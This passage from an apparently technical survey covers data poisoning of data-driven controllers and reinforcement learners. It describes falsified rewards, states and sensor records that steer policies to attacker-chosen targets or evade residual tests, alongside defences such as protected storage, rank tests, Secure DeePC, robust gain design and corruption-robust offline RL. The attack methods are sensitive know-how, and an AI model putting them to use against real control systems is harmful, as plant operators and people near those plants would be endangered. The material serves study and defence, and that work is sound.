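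With a linear plant and a quadratic cost, the target policy must have the form u = Kx + k, where k is a constant offset, and must be optimal for some admissible quadratic cost. Ma and colleagues meet both requirements by computing the target as the solution to an LQR problem whose cost the attacker chooses. In their example, a vehicle moving in two dimensions should drive to the origin, and the data contain 400 recorded steps. The false rewards lead it to the point (0, 1) instead. The change in the rewards has a norm of 0.73, about 0.65% of the rewards' own norm of 112.94.

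The gain matrix hardly changes in this example, and almost all the harm is in the offset. The temperature plant shows why an eigenvalue check would miss it. With the correct gain of −0.79 and an added offset of 0.59, the closed loop is

x(k+1) = 0.41x(k) + 0.59

which settles at 1. The factor is still 0.41 and the loop is as stable as before, but the temperature stays one unit above its target.

Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, examine how far false costs can move a policy. If D is the matrix of weights on the state and E the matrix of weights on the input, then for small falsifications

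‖K′ − K‖ ≤ c₁‖D′ − D‖ + c₂‖E′ − E‖

with a similar bound for the offset. Small accidental errors in the cost therefore do limited damage. On the temperature plant, raising the weight on the state by a tenth changes the gain only from −0.794 to −0.809. The bound also tells an attacker roughly how much falsification a distant target requires. As printed, however, c₂ has 1 − ‖E⁻¹‖ in a denominator, so it is usable only if all the eigenvalues of E exceed one. In Huang and Zhu's own example they are 0.5. A designer can get round this by multiplying all the costs by the same factor, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

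Huang and Zhu also point out that a destabilising gain cannot be optimal for positive cost weights, so the attacker cannot produce one by falsifying costs. Some stabilising gains cannot be produced this way either, and Huang and Zhu derive conditions for identifying them. For the temperature plant without a discount, positive weights on x² and u² give only gains between −1.2 and about −0.37. A gain of −0.3, for example, stabilises the plant but is not optimal for any such weights.

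Their claim about destabilising gains needs a qualification when the learner discounts later costs, because the optimal closed loop can then itself be unstable. Its eigenvalues may have magnitudes up to 1/√γ, which is about 1.05 for the discount factor γ = 0.9 in both papers' vehicle examples. A smaller γ raises this limit, and the earlier optimum for γ = 0.1 was unstable.

In Huang and Zhu's example, a vehicle moving in three dimensions should return to the origin. Changing the recorded costs by 2.296% of their norm makes it stop at (1, 0, −1) instead. Unlike Ma and colleagues, Huang and Zhu require the false costs to be an exact quadratic function of the recorded states and inputs, which makes the costs look more plausible. They also attack a learner that uses a stream of cost signals to improve its policy during operation. After about twenty updates, the learned offset was (0.523, 0.008,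 −0.514), close to the attacker's target of (0.532, 0, −0.532), while the true optimum was zero.

Forcing a target policy by altering the states is harder to calculate, because false states also change the fitted plant model, and the constraints then contain products of the attacker's unknowns. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems* (King, Do and Chen, 2023) develops an algorithm for this case that keeps the changes to the data as small as possible, and demonstrates it in several case studies.

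### False measurements in a predictive controller

A data-driven predictive controller replans repeatedly, as in model predictive control, rather than computing a fixed gain. In place of a model, it uses a combination of recorded stretches of data that matches the latest measurements and continues into a good plan. An attacker can therefore also corrupt the plan by altering the latest measurements, which affect it as directly as the old records do.

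In *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) leave the archive intact and add errors to the six most recent outputs. They call this online poisoning, although it is closer to falsifying sensor readings than to altering training data. The attacker wants to push the planned inputs towards a chosen sequence, which again gives a bilevel problem. Solving it exactly is computationally intractable in general, so they calculate how the plan responds to very small measurement errors and use this to choose the most effective errors within the budget.

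Yu and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a circle while the attacker tried to push it sideways. The calculated errors raised the tracking error more than ten times as much as random errors of the same size. A linear system of two masses joined by springs was less sensitive. They present these results as a worst case, in which the attacker knows every parameter of the controller. There is no settled way to choose the controller's regularisation weights, which determine how strictly a plan must fit the data. Yu and colleagues propose that designers compare different weights by how well the controller performs under attack.

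### Misleading an adversary who is learning

An adversary who has to learn about a plant from data can be manipulated in the same way. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025), the adversary can apply inputs to a plant and measure its state, but does not know its dynamics. The adversary wants to learn a gain that disturbs the plant as much as possible for a given effort. The defender, who knows the dynamics, adds a feedback term while the adversary collects data. This term temporarily changes how the plant behaves, so the adversary learns an attack suited to the altered plant rather than the real one.

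For example, the temperature plant under the LQR gain obeys x(k+1) = 0.41x(k) + a(k), where a is the adversary's input. If the adversary maximises the sum of x² − 4a², its best attack is a = 0.20x, which raises the closed-loop factor from 0.41 to 0.61. If the defender switches to a gain of −1.1 while the adversary is learning, the adversary measures a factor of 0.1 and learns the weaker attack a = 0.03x. Once the defender returns to the LQR gain, that attack raises the factor only to 0.44. The controller is less efficient during the deception, with an LQR cost of 2.23 from x = 1 instead of 1.95.

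Fotiadis and colleagues work in continuous time and let the defender choose which attack the adversary should learn. The defender applies deceptive feedback to the plant, chosen to minimise the distance between the learned attack and the preferred one plus a penalty on the size of the feedback. The penalty keeps the plant close to its normal behaviour and helps keep it stable. Because the feedback changes the plant itself and leaves the adversary's measurements accurate, the result holds for any learning algorithm that finds the optimum for the data.

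In simulations of an aircraft, adversaries deceived in this way learned attacks that degraded performance less. The defender needs to know what the adversary is trying to maximise, although Fotiadis and colleagues also analyse errors in that knowledge. The deception must also be active while the adversary collects data, because an adversary who has already recorded the plant's normal behaviour can learn the stronger attack from those records.

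## Checking suspect records and designing a controller despite them

A designer with suspect records can test them for signs of tampering, rebuild the doubtful parts from better measurements, or choose a gain that tolerates errors up to a stated size. Which method works depends on what the attacker could change. If the attacker could change some stored outputs without limit, no test on the data alone can certify that those outputs are genuine.

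### Two plants with the same record

Shinohara and colleagues prove this with a construction that needs only two sensors. Suppose the temperature plant has two thermometers. The operator keeps the inputs and the first thermometer's readings in protected storage, but an attacker can edit the second's. The first thermometer reads the deviation x. The second reads x on plant 1 and, because it is calibrated differently there, 2x on plant 2.

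| Readings | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thermometer, both plants | 1 | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| Second thermometer, plant 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| Second thermometer, plant 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| Second thermometer, plant 2, after the attack | 1 | 1.2 | 0.44 |

On plant 2, the attacker subtracts the first thermometer's readings from the second's. The stored record is then identical to the honest record of plant 1, so any test that accepts the honest record also accepts the false one. The same construction works generally on noise-free linear plants with at least one unprotected output. It also means that the operator cannot be certain which sensor's records are false.

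Engineers often deal with faulty sensors by adding more of them. If the designer knows that three thermometers all read x and that at most one record is false, a record that disagrees with the other two must be the false one. But this comparison depends on the measurement matrix C in y = Cx, which a designer who has only data does not know. Records in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2 could then come from three unaltered thermometers, one of them twice as sensitive as the others, and records in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1 could come from the same thermometers after an attacker halved the readings of the more sensitive one. Adding sensors does not remove this ambiguity, and neither does knowing how many the attacker altered.

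The attacker's freedom also limits what a designer can do with unprotected records. If a plant fits the protected records, the attacker could have produced any unprotected records by adding the difference between them and that plant's true outputs. The unprotected records therefore can't rule out any such plant. Shinohara and colleagues prove that the best worst-case performance a designer can guarantee from all the records is the same as from the protected records alone. This result requires that the attacker can make arbitrary changes, so the unprotected records may still be useful against a weaker attacker.

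Safety limits on unprotected outputs have a similar problem. Suppose the second thermometer's reading must stay between −3 and 3. The stored data cannot rule out a plant on which this thermometer reads 10x, and on that plant a deviation of 0.5 would break the limit. Even if the real plant never comes near the limit, the designer cannot guarantee this from the stored data. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that the records of every output with a hard safety limit should be kept in protected storage.

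### What tests can find under stronger assumptions

Tests become more useful when the designer knows something about the plant, the noise or the attacker's access. Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, studies plants with random disturbances. The designer fits A and B by least squares and examines the residuals, the part of each successor state that the fitted model does not explain:

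r(k) = x(k+1) − Âx(k) − B̂u(k)

where Â and B̂ are the fitted values. If an attacker's changes are independent of the disturbances, they cannot lower the expected variance of the residuals and usually raise it. A designer who knows the variance of the disturbances can therefore check whether the residuals are too large. False states also leave a pattern over time. If someone raises one recorded state of the temperature plant by 0.1, the residual for the step into that state rises by 0.1, and the residual for the next step falls by 0.12. Disturbances that are independent over time do not produce such a correlation between neighbouring residuals.

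Even small changes can be easy to detect. Using 200 samples from a simulated four-state plant, Russo computed attacks that maximized the residuals within a limit on the size of the changes. The variance test detected these attacks easily even when the limit was small.

An attacker could also replace the recorded inputs with new random numbers from the same distribution. These inputs would look normal on their own but have no relation to the states, so on a stable plant the fitted B would tend to zero as the record grew. Russo tests for this with a partial F-test, which compares the residuals of models fitted with and without the inputs. An F-statistic above about 4 would normally count as evidence that the inputs affect the state. On a one-state plant with A = 0.7, B = 0.5 and 100 samples, it was about 29 for the original record and 0.62 for the altered one.

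An attacker who knows the tests can alter the data without failing them. Russo searched for changes to 500 samples that maximized the error in the fitted model while limiting the change in the residual variance, the F-statistic and the residual correlations. With all these limits at 5%, and the changes to the data below 5% of its norm, the error in the fitted A had an average norm of about 2, and the test statistics showed no anomaly. Russo suggests encrypting or watermarking the data as a countermeasure.

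Physical knowledge of the plant can expose some attacks that residuals cannot, such as the shift of Digge and colleagues. But *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who knows the plant and the test can destabilise the closed loop without changing a residual score that accounts for prior knowledge.

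The designer may also have reason to think the attacker had access only some of the time, for example because a software update or a new login interrupted it. *Detection and Identification of Sensor Attacks Using Partially Attack-Free Data* (Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg, 2025) assumes that the operator added a small random signal to the inputs and that the record contains one unbroken clean stretch, though the operator does not know where.

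Their test slides a window along the record and computes the rank of a data matrix at each position. For the temperature plant with one thermometer, each column of the matrix can hold two consecutive inputs and two consecutive readings. The plant equation y(k+1) = 1.2y(k) + u(k) relates three of these four numbers, so the matrix has rank 3 when the readings are true. When the window moves past the end of the clean stretch, the first false reading violates the equation and the rank rises to 4. This reveals the attack even if every sensor's readings are false outside the clean stretch.

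The clean stretch has to be long enough. With m inputs, p outputs, n states and q consecutive samples in each column, where q is at least n + 1, the guarantee requires

(m + p + 1)q − 1

clean samples. The temperature plant needs 5. The batch reactor, with two inputs and all four states measured, needs 34, more than twice the 15 samples from which De Persis and Tesi computed a stabilising gain.

The rank can stay constant even when an attacker has altered the record, because the clean stretch may be too short or the alterations may run throughout the record, as in the example with two thermometers. The exact test also assumes a noise-free plant, since random noise would raise the rank of a matrix built from unaltered data to 4 as well. Once the test has detected an attack, a related procedure can identify the affected sensors if the clean stretch is long enough. It checks every possible set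 of sensors, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

### Rebuilding the records from live measurements

In 2026, Shinohara and colleagues proposed Secure DeePC, an algorithm that uses live measurements to repair the stored records and assumes that those measurements are genuine. It builds on data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), a controller of the same type as the one Yu and colleagues attacked.

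DeePC cuts the record into overlapping stretches, each with a past part and a future part. It then looks for a list of weights g that combines these stretches into a plan:

(past inputs) g = latest inputs

(past outputs) g = latest outputs

(future inputs) g = planned inputs

(future outputs) g = predicted outputs

DeePC chooses the plan that minimises its objective function while satisfying these equations and the limits on inputs and outputs. If the plant is linear and noise-free, and the recorded inputs varied enough, it chooses the same inputs as model predictive control with a perfect model. False outputs in the archive lead to false predictions, which can destabilise the plant.

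Secure DeePC works in four steps:

1. It starts by planning with the protected outputs alone and ignores limits on the others. It also adds a small random signal to the inputs, and tightens the limits on the planned inputs to leave room for it.
2. Once the live inputs have varied enough, it fits a linear map from the most recent inputs and protected outputs to the current unprotected outputs.
3. It applies this map to the archived inputs and protected outputs, which gives the values that the unprotected sensors must originally have recorded.
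4. It switches to ordinary DeePC, using the rebuilt archive and enforcing all the limits.

On plant 2, where the second thermometer reads 2x, the live measurements would give the map

y₂(k) = 2.4y₁(k−1) + 2u(k−1)

where y₁ and y₂ are the two thermometers' readings. Applied to the archive, the map gives 2.4 for step 1 and 0.88 for step 2. The stored values are 1.2 and 0.44, so the operator now knows exactly what the attacker changed. Step 0 remains unknown because the archive contains nothing before it. None of this contradicts the impossibility result, which concerns stored data alone.

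The repair is exact only if the plant is linear, controllable and noise-free, and the protected outputs are enough to determine its state. The past part of each stretch must also have at least as many steps as the plant has states, and the inputs in the part of the archive that remains after rebuilding must have varied enough. Under these conditions, Secure DeePC matches model predictive control after a finite time with probability one, as long as the planning problem has a solution at the switch and afterwards.

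Shinohara and colleagues tested the algorithm on a linearised model of an inverted pendulum on a cart. The archive held 120 samples of the cart's position, the pendulum's angle and the cart's velocity, and only the velocity records were unprotected. The attacker subtracted the recorded position from the recorded velocity, as in the example with two thermometers. DeePC diverged in all 20 trials when it used the full poisoned archive, even with regularisation. When it used only the protected records, DeePC followed the reference well but broke the velocity limit at around 5 and 15 seconds. Secure DeePC broke the velocity limit slightly at the start, before it began enforcing that limit, and then stayed within all the limits.

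The initial violation of the velocity limit is a practical drawback of the method. With one input and ten past steps, it takes until step 39, or 3.9 seconds into the simulation, to be certain that the random signal has varied the inputs enough. A plant that cannot tolerate a few seconds without the velocity limit would need protected velocity records from the start. Noise is a more serious problem because it prevents the method from recovering the map exactly. Shinohara and colleagues leave noisy plants to future work, along with attackers who can falsify both stored and live data.

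### One gain for every plant that fits the records

Secure DeePC depends on records that the attacker could not touch. If the attacker could alter every record, but only by a bounded amount, the designer can instead look for a gain that works whatever the changes were. Kaminaga and Sasahara (2025), in *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation*, give a way to compute such a gain. Their method requires one gain to stabilise every plant that could have produced the records after some change within the bound, and these plants include the real one if the bound is correct.

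Take the temperature plant's two transitions, from 1 to 1.2 with input 0 and from 1.2 to 0.44 with input −1, and treat them as separate one-step experiments. Suppose the attacker could change only the two successor states, and that the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most δ. A plant with parameters A and B is then consistent with the records if

(1.2 − A)² + (0.44 − 1.2A + B)² ≤ δ²

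The consistent plants fill an ellipse centred on A = 1.2 and B = 1. To find the gains that stabilise all of them, recall that the closed-loop factor is a weighted sum of the successor states. For a gain K, the weights are 1 + 1.2K and −K. Changes of total size δ can move this sum by at most δ times the length of the weight vector, so the gain is safe if

|1.2 + K| + δ√((1 + 1.2K)² + K²) < 1

The range of safe gains shrinks as the bound grows:

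| Bound δ | Gains that stabilise every consistent plant |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 to −0.20 |
| 0.1 | −1.96 to −0.27 |
| 0.3 | −1.63 to −0.40 |
| 0.5 | −1.41 to −0.52 |
| 0.7 | −1.25 to −0.71 |
| 0.78 | −1.20 to −0.94 |
| 0.8 | None |

At a bound of about 0.786, no gain is guaranteed to stabilise every consistent plant, because the consistent plants then include one with A = 1 and B = 0. Heating has no effect on that plant and a deviation never dies out, whatever the gain. The LQR gain of −0.79 loses its guarantee at a smaller bound of about 0.75.

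The method can protect against an attack that defeats an ordinary design. Suppose the attacker changes the successors to 0.35 and −0.58, a total change of about 1.33. A designer who trusts this record fits A = 0.35 and B = 1 and computes an LQR gain of −0.18, which leaves the real plant unstable, with a closed-loop factor of 1.02. A designer who allows for changes of up to 1.33 finds that only gains between about −0.49 and −0.30 are safe. These gains stabilize the real plant, with factors between 0.71 and 0.90. The protection depends on choosing a large enough bound, which the designer cannot determine from the data.

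Plants with several states have no such simple formula. The designer looks for a gain K and a positive definite matrix P that satisfy

P − (A + BK)P(A + BK)ᵀ ≻ 0

for every consistent A and B, where ≻ 0 means that the matrix is positive definite. This proves that K stabilises all of these plants, but it is a separate condition for each of infinitely many plants. The matrix S-lemma turns them into a single condition.

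The idea is easiest to see with one state, where P can be 1. Let f(A, B) be δ² minus the left-hand side of the inequality that defines the ellipse, so that f is at least zero for consistent plants. Let g(A, B) = 1 − (A + BK)², which is positive for plants that K stabilises. Suppose there are numbers α ≥ 0 and β > 0 such that

g(A, B) ≥ αf(A, B) + β for all A and B

Then g is positive wherever f is at least zero, so K stabilises every consistent plant. For example, when K = −0.79 and δ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0.29 satisfy the inequality. The lemma also establishes the converse, that suitable α and β exist if K stabilises every consistent plant. Replacing the infinitely many conditions therefore excludes no gain that satisfies them.

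With several states, f and g become quadratic functions with matrix values, and the inequality requires one large matrix to be positive semidefinite. That matrix contains products of the unknowns K and P. Substituting L = KP and applying the Schur complement, a standard rearrangement, gives a linear matrix inequality in P, L, α and β, which a solver can handle efficiently. If the solver finds a solution, the gain is K = LP⁻¹. If no solution exists, no gain has a single P that works for all the consistent plants, although some gain might still stabilise all of them.

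Kaminaga and Sasahara extend the lemma to cases where the starting states and inputs may also be false. The set of consistent plants can then be unbounded or non-convex, which earlier versions of the lemma did not allow. For the temperature plant, the right-hand side of the consistency condition becomes δ²(1 + A² + B²), where δ now bounds the largest singular value of the whole matrix of changes. Because the set of consistent plants is larger, a common gain exists only up to a bound of about 0.42, instead of 0.786.

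A guaranteed gain can sometimes be found from data that do not determine the whole plant. In one of Kaminaga and Sasahara's examples, a transport aircraft has two inputs, but only one of them varies in the five recorded samples. The method still finds a stabilising gain, which leaves the other input at zero. In another test on the same aircraft, the guaranteed performance improved as the number of samples grew from 10 to 1,000 and approached what a designer could achieve with the true model. The data changes in that test were drawn at random from the permitted set. The guarantee would also hold for changes chosen by an attacker, but the guaranteed performance might then improve more slowly.

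A limit on each entry, such as 0.1 per reading, cannot be written directly as a single quadratic condition, so the designer has to enclose all the permitted changes in a larger set that can. Choosing the smallest such set first and the gain afterwards can fail where another set would work, because the smallest set may still include plants that are hard to stabilise together. Kaminaga and Sasahara choose the set and the gain at the same time, and show that this problem also reduces to linear matrix inequalities. For a one-state plant with A = 1.2 and B = 0.6, twenty samples and errors of up to 0.15 per entry, the joint method found a gain where the two-stage method found none, even though the joint method's set of plants was larger. On the aircraft, with limits between about 0.0016 and 0.0025 per entry, the joint method's success rate was over 75% higher than the two-stage method's.

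## Training a reinforcement-learning policy on partly corrupted experience

Kaminaga and Sasahara search for one gain that suits every plausible plant, but this approach has no direct counterpart for a neural policy. Training a neural policy is often also vulnerable because the algorithm estimates each state's value from the estimated values of the states that follow it, so a false record can distort the policy in states whose own records are correct.

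### How a false record affects other states

Consider a plant with three states and a discount factor of 0.9. From A, the controller can switch the plant to mode B or mode C, and earns nothing for the switch. The plant then stays in that mode and earns 1 per step in B or 0.8 per step in C. The value V of a state is the highest expected return from it, which obeys the Bellman equation

V(s) = max over actions of [reward + 0.9 × V(next state)]

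For B this gives V(B) = 1 + 0.9V(B), so V(B) is 10. Similarly, V(C) is 8. From A, switching to B is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and switching to C is worth 7.2, so the learner chooses B.

Suppose an attacker raises the recorded reward in C from 0.8 to 1.1. The learner counts the false 0.3 at every later step, which adds 3 to V(C). Switching to C now appears to be worth 9.9, so the learner chooses it. The true return from A falls from 9 to 7.2, although the attacker did not change any record of A.

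False transitions can do the same with honest rewards. If the attacker rewrites 30% of B's records so that the plant seems to have slipped back to A, B looks slightly worse than C:

| Records | V(B) | V(C) | Value of switching to B | Value of switching to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Reward in C raised to 1.1 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 30% of B's records lead to A | 7.96 | 8 | 7.16 | 7.2 |

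A neural network can spread the error further, because it uses the same parameters to estimate the values of many states.

### When an attacker can enforce a policy cheaply

Ma and colleagues' attacker edited a finished dataset, whereas VA2C-P, presented in 2021 in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, was an early attack on online learning. Without knowing the environment's dynamics, it prevented several deep reinforcement learning agents from learning a good policy, or led them to a policy the attacker had chosen. Such results show that an attack can work, but they don't identify which tasks would resist it.

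Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) answer the title question of *When Can You Poison Rewards?* for linear Markov decision processes, where the reward and transition probabilities for a state and action are linear in d features φ(s,a). The attacker sees each reward and may replace it. An attack counts as efficient if, over T episodes, the total size of its changes grows more slowly than T while the learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes.

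To find out whether a cheap attack exists, they look for false reward parameters θ′ that

maximise g

subject to, at every step and in every state the target policy visits,

Q′(s, target action) ≥ Q′(s, any other action) + g

φ(s, target action)ᵀθ′ = φ(s, target action)ᵀθ

‖θ′‖ ≤ √d

Here θ denotes the true reward parameters, and Q′ is an action's expected return under the false rewards. The problem is convex, and standard solvers handle it efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions. An attack that needs little total change to the rewards exists exactly when the largest g is positive. The equality means that the attacker leaves the rewards unchanged when the learner takes the actions the attacker wants. A learner whose average loss tends to zero tries other actions in an ever smaller share of episodes, so the attacker needs to alter rewards less and less often.

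A one-step choice between B and C shows both outcomes. If the learner estimates the two rewards separately, the attacker can report a reward of 0.7 whenever the learner picks B and leave the reward for C unchanged. The learner soon settles on C. If the learner instead models the reward as θ times the plant's throughput, which is 1 in B and 0.8 in C, any positive θ makes B look better. To make θ negative, the attacker would also have to falsify the reward for C every time the learner picks it, and the total corruption would keep growing. In the convex problem, the equality fixes θ′ at 1, so g is −0.2.

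Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the prediction on three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car that must climb a hill, and a pendulum. The attacker wanted the robot to run backwards, the car to climb the opposite hill, and the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees. For each task, they collected 100 learned linear representations predicted to be vulnerable and 100 predicted to be robust, and trained for up to 20,000 episodes. The attacker reached the goal in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable cases and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones.

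The prediction is therefore accurate for the learned representations but less informative about the physical task. Training the representation involves chance, and the same robot came out vulnerable in some runs and robust in others. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that the result may not carry over to the original, nonlinear environment. A robust label also applies to only one target policy, and an attacker who can falsify rewards indefinitely may still succeed. The label provides little assurance for offline learning, where the attacker edits the dataset once. In that setting, Ma and colleagues could enforce any target policy when states and actions were finite.

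### What a share of arbitrary records can cost

Defences for offline learning usually start from a contamination model. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who inspects all N transitions and replaces up to a fraction e of them with arbitrary data. The aim is to determine how far the learned policy's return must fall below the best achievable return, even with unlimited data.

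Zhang and colleagues prove that for some tasks the loss is at least of order

dHe

where H is the number of steps in an episode. With finitely many states and actions, d is the number of state-action pairs. Take 10,000 records spread over 100 pairs. At least one pair has no more than 100 records, so an attacker who may alter only 0.5% of the dataset, or 50 records, can falsify half of what the learner knows about that pair. The learner cannot tell whether its high rewards are genuine. More data collected in the same proportions would not help, because the attacker's allowance grows with the dataset. The argument needs only false rewards, and it holds however the designer spreads the records over the pairs.

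The matching defence modifies value iteration, which works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step, the algorithm

1. adds each recorded reward to the estimated value of the recorded next state;
2. fits these sums to the features by robust regression, whose error stays bounded however extreme the false records are;
3. optionally subtracts a penalty from the estimate for each action, larger where there are fewer similar records;
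4. selects the action with the highest estimate.

The penalty in step 3 is called pessimism. Without it, the method already works if the data cover every direction in feature space. Let ξ be the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which measures the weakest coverage. The loss that remains with unlimited data is then at most of order

(σ + H)H²e/ξ

where σ is the noise level of the rewards. Since ξ is at most 1/d, the best case is about H³de, which agrees with the lower bound apart from the powers of H. The algorithm does not need to know e, provided the robust regression does not, but the bound becomes useless once e exceeds ξ.

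*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) measures corruption by its total size ζ instead of the share of altered records. In the linear case with good coverage, its bound contains a corruption term of order dζ/N, which nearly matches a lower bound.

### Why coverage matters

Real datasets rarely cover everything, since operators mostly record the plant's normal operation. Suppose a controller must choose between two valve settings. Of 100,000 recorded runs, 99,000 use setting 1, which succeeded half the time, and 1,000 use setting 2, which always succeeded. If the records are accurate, setting 2 is clearly better. But if an attacker altered 1% of all the records, every success under setting 2 could be false, and its true success rate could be zero.

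The same data fit both explanations, and a policy based on the wrong one loses half a success per run. Zhang and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that, without full coverage, no algorithm can both approach the best return on clean data and withstand corruption unless it is told whether the data are clean or corrupted. The designer therefore has to supply an upper limit on e. An online learner could resolve the ambiguity by trying setting 2 more often.

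With e set to 1%, a pessimistic learner chooses setting 1, whose success rate cannot be below about 49%. With finitely many states and actions, Zhang and colleagues' penalty is roughly

H√(e/ν)

where ν is the share of records with that state and action. For these one-step runs it is 1 for setting 2 and 0.1 for setting 1. The penalty for setting 1 is ten times the shift of about 0.01 that the attacker could actually cause. A penalty of He/ν would be tighter here, but in linear problems with many features, penalties of that kind grow out of control where coverage is poor.

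The resulting loss is of order √e, so cutting the corrupted share e from 4% to 1% only halves the bound on the loss. The bound also contains √κ. With finitely many states and actions, κ is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy uses a state-action pair and how often the data contain it. The guarantee therefore holds against any policy that the data cover reasonably well, but does not extend to better policies that the data cover poorly.

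Zhang and colleagues left open whether a better method could achieve a loss proportional to e under weak coverage, and later work has continued to find √e dependence. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, obtain nearly linear dependence on e under full coverage and √e dependence under weaker coverage when several agents learn from preferences. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, find an error proportional to √e when the environment changes in response to the deployed policy.

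Bounds that grow with the number of features, d, are useless when there are more features than records. In a purely theoretical paper, *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) assume that only s of the d features matter, though the learner does not know which. A penalty computed separately for each state and action is far too large in this setting, so they use an actor-critic method that judges a policy as a whole. This reduces the loss from order √(dκe) to order √(sκe). But the regression behind this result is computationally intractable in general, and a faster version has a squared error that grows with √e instead of e.

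Weak coverage also helps an attacker in practice. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that gaps in coverage compound over time. If certain actions are twice as common under the learned policy as in the data at each of ten steps, the whole sequence is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as common. In their experiments, small changes to 1% of the dataset, concentrated on rare sequences of behaviour, reduced performance by up to 90%. A designer who knows which manoeuvres are rare in the records can collect more examples of them, or protect those records first.

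### Neural algorithms that tolerate corruption

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) compared neural algorithms in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* by altering 30% of the records for three simulated robots, Half Cheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. They added random noise to the observations, actions, rewards or next states in separate tests, then ran the trained policies in the unaltered simulator.

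Two algorithms built on pessimism, EDAC and MSG, lost more than 60% of their clean scores. This seems to contradict the theory, but these algorithms penalise actions that are missing from the dataset and trust the records they do have. Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, lost 31%. It trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those that seem better than average:

maximise the sum of exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))) log π(a|s)

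where Q and V are learned values, π is the policy and β sets how strongly the weights favour good actions. False records can distort the weights, but the policy still stays close to recorded behaviour. Plain imitation, which ignores rewards altogether, lost only 0.4%. Its average score was low, however, because it copied poor actions along with good ones.

Yang and colleagues' own algorithm, robust IQL or RIQL, makes three changes to IQL. It rescales all observations to a common range. It also trains several Q networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates, because the networks disagree more about corrupted records, which therefore receive less weight. The most important change in their tests was the Huber loss for the prediction error x:

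x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

False next states produce a few very large errors. Under a squared loss, an error of 10 influences the estimate ten times as much as an error of 1. Under the Huber loss with δ = 1, both errors have the same influence.

Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. Averaged over the three robots, they were:

| Corrupted part | IQL, random | RIQL, random | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
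|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Actions | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Rewards | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next states | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
| All four | 43.6 | 60.0 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

RIQL's advantage is greatest when next states are false, a case in which IQL almost fails. Corrupted observations remain difficult. Yang and colleagues attribute this difficulty to an additional distribution shift, since a policy trained on false observations has to act on genuine ones. With random noise in Half Cheetah's observations, even plain imitation scored higher than RIQL (33.4 against 27.3).

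RIQL did better against deliberately chosen observation errors than against random ones, so a stronger attack must exist and the adversarial scores are not a worst case. Yang and colleagues computed most of the adversarial changes using value functions they had trained beforehand, rather than by attacking RIQL itself. For the rewards, they reversed the sign.

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a more selective attack that made larger changes to the records with the most influence on the value estimates. On Walker2d, it cut the returns of three other offline algorithms, CQL, BCQ and BEAR, by up to 82% to 85%, but IQL's by only 14% to 33%. However, IQL's return without the attack was less than half of CQL's, so at the mildest setting CQL still had a much higher return after the attack. The experiments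 did not include RIQL.

### Later methods and what still defeats them

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, keep the algorithm but change how it trains the value network. They suspect that corrupted data lead training to sharp minima, where a small change in the parameters greatly increases the loss. To favour flat minima, each update moves the parameters a short way in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters.

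With 30% of the records adversarially corrupted, the average score rose from 22.5 to 36.0 for IQL, but only from 38.2 to 40.1 for RIQL. Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent, but RIQL's average score fell in three of the six adversarial settings. Each result is based on three training runs, and some varied widely.

Their baseline results also depended heavily on the kind of corruption. They tested only two kinds, corrupted observations and a mixture of corrupted observations, actions and rewards. Under random corruption, RIQL scored 34.0 and ordinary IQL 34.5, so RIQL's earlier advantage disappeared. Under the adversarial mixture, no method scored above about 21 on Half Cheetah or Walker2d. The attack again used a separately trained agent.

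*ADG* (2025) uses diffusion models to try to restore the dataset before training. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) extends RIQL to policies that continue learning online, with 30% of the offline data and half of the online trajectories corrupted.

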